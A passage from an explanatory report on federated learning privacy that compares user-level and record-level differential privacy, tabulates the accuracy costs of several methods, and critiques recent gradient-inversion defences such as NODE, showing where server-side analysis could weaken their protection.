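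The attacks also worked better when the training data came from one hospital, school or health region and the non-members came from others. They worked better even when the two sets of records came from the same US census but had been extracted by different researchers. In that test, differentially private training made little difference to the attack.

As with the heart patients, an attack could succeed here by recognising the group instead of the individual. On the school data, van Dartel and colleagues found that their attack was right only 50.3% of the time when the non-members came from the same school as the members. Differential privacy isn't meant to hide what a model learns about a whole school, since the model would learn nearly the same thing without any one pupil. Humphries and colleagues say that their results do not reveal a flaw in differential privacy.

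In federated learning, however, the group may be a single user. If every record in a cluster came from one phone, an attacker who recognises the cluster learns something about that phone's owner. User-level privacy directly limits this, but record-level privacy doesn't.

### What user-level privacy covers and costs

For user-level privacy, a phone clips its whole update instead of each record's gradient, then adds enough noise to hide an update of the maximum length. The limit applies to the total, so it holds whether the update came from twenty copies of one photo or twenty unrelated photos. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound of 1.65 covers all the photos together. If the user takes part in several rounds, $\epsilon$ has to account for all of them.

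User-level differential privacy does not cover dependence between users. If fifty party guests photograph the same child, a guarantee of $\epsilon = 0.5$ for each guest weakens to $\epsilon = 25$ for the child. A patient whose scans are at several hospitals has the same problem when each hospital counts as one user.

User-level privacy usually reduces accuracy more than record-level privacy, because the noise has to hide a larger contribution. The loss can be greater when users' data differ. If 20 users send updates of length one with pairwise cosines of 0.5, the average update has a length of 0.72. If the cosines are only 0.1, the updates cancel more and the average has a length of 0.38, while the noise stays the same. Clipping can also remove more from the updates of users whose data fit the shared model poorly, since those updates tend to be longer.

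Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, measured accuracy with 20 users, each of whom drew 80% of their records from a few dominant classes. DP-FedAvg is the standard user-level method, while CENTAUR and PPSGD let each user keep part of the model private. All three used $\epsilon = 4$, and users added noise to their updates before the server combined them. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

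| Method | Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no added noise | 72.8 | 85.7 | 70.0 | 57.0 |
| DP-FedAvg | 35.1 | 59.9 | 29.1 | 27.3 |
| CENTAUR | 68.8 | 83.1 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| PPSGD | 71.2 | 84.5 | 52.2 | 50.0 |

On CIFAR-10, DP-FedAvg lost 41 percentage points of accuracy. Its accuracy with 100 users was 32.0%, barely better than with 20. PPSGD lost less than two points on the character and clothing tasks but 18 on CIFAR-10, so the loss depends heavily on the task and on how much of the model users share.

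The experiment had no comparison group of users with similar data, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from differences between users. Twenty users is also very few for user-level privacy. In a system with millions of phones, the noise from different users would largely average out.

### Whether recent defences were tested on similar records

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of how differences in data affect federated learning, says that whether data are IID is "usually secondary" when choosing a defence against gradient inversion. Tests of three defences published in 2026 provide little evidence for or against this advice, because they did not compare varied batches with skewed or near-duplicate ones.

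Guo, Huang and colleagues built a defence called HyperFL++, in which each user trains a second network, the generator, to produce most of the model's parameters. The user sends only the generator and keeps its input and the final classifier private. Their users had skewed data during training, but they attacked batches of one image, which can't be skewed or repetitive. On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered the PSNR of Geiping and colleagues' attack from 16.2 to 8.3. This is encouraging because single images are normally the easiest to recover, but it doesn't show whether many updates from one phone would reveal a face that appears in all its photos, or identify the phone.

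Wang and Su (2026), in *TIP*, also attacked batches of one and measured accuracy on IID data. Their defence adds noise to the fine detail of the filters that matter most for classification. Each user finds these filters using one random record from each class they hold. A user whose phone holds only photos labelled "child" would therefore choose the filters using a single photo, and the tests don't show how well that would work.

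*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) introduces a defence called NODE and comes closest to testing a defence on similar records. Ren and Zhang simulated three users, with training batches of 16 images from CIFAR-10 or a set of chest X-rays. A CIFAR-10 batch of that size must repeat at least one label, and chest X-rays all look somewhat alike. On the X-rays, the strongest attack's reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.95 without a defence and 0.06 with NODE at its stronger setting, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.3%. Ren and Zhang did not vary the class mix or the resemblance between images, so the effect of either remains unknown.

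NODE adds noise that is perpendicular to the true gradient and whose length is a fixed multiple of the gradient's length. At the stronger setting, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient, so the cosine between the true and noisy gradients is always 0.1. Ren and Zhang argue that this gives the same differential privacy as ordinary noise if no record's gradient is more than $b$ times as long as the average gradient. The equivalent noise level is the ratio of the noise's length to the gradient's length, divided by $b$.

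An unusual record weakens that guarantee. If the model already fits nineteen portraits so well that their gradients are close to zero, and a hospital letter has a gradient of length one, the average gradient has length 0.05. In this case $b$ is 20, and the equivalent noise level falls from about 10 to 0.5.

The argument also has a more basic flaw, because NODE doesn't meet differential privacy's requirement that results likely under one dataset remain possible under its neighbour. A server that had narrowed the batch down to two possibilities could compute both gradients and check which one leaves a remainder that is exactly perpendicular and of the right length. Only the true gradient would normally pass, however strong the noise. A server with no candidates can't run this check, so NODE may still stop image reconstruction.

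Repetitive data could also weaken NODE's protection against reconstruction. If a user sent 100 updates with the same true gradient and fresh noise each time, a server could average them and raise the cosine with the true gradient from 0.1 to about 0.7. In Ren and Zhang's tests on CIFAR-10, a single update with a cosine of 0.7 allowed reconstructions with an SSIM of 0.96, almost as good as with no defence. Real gradients change as the model learns, so averaging would help the server less. But it would probably help more against a user who trains on pictures of the same child in every round than against one whose photos vary.
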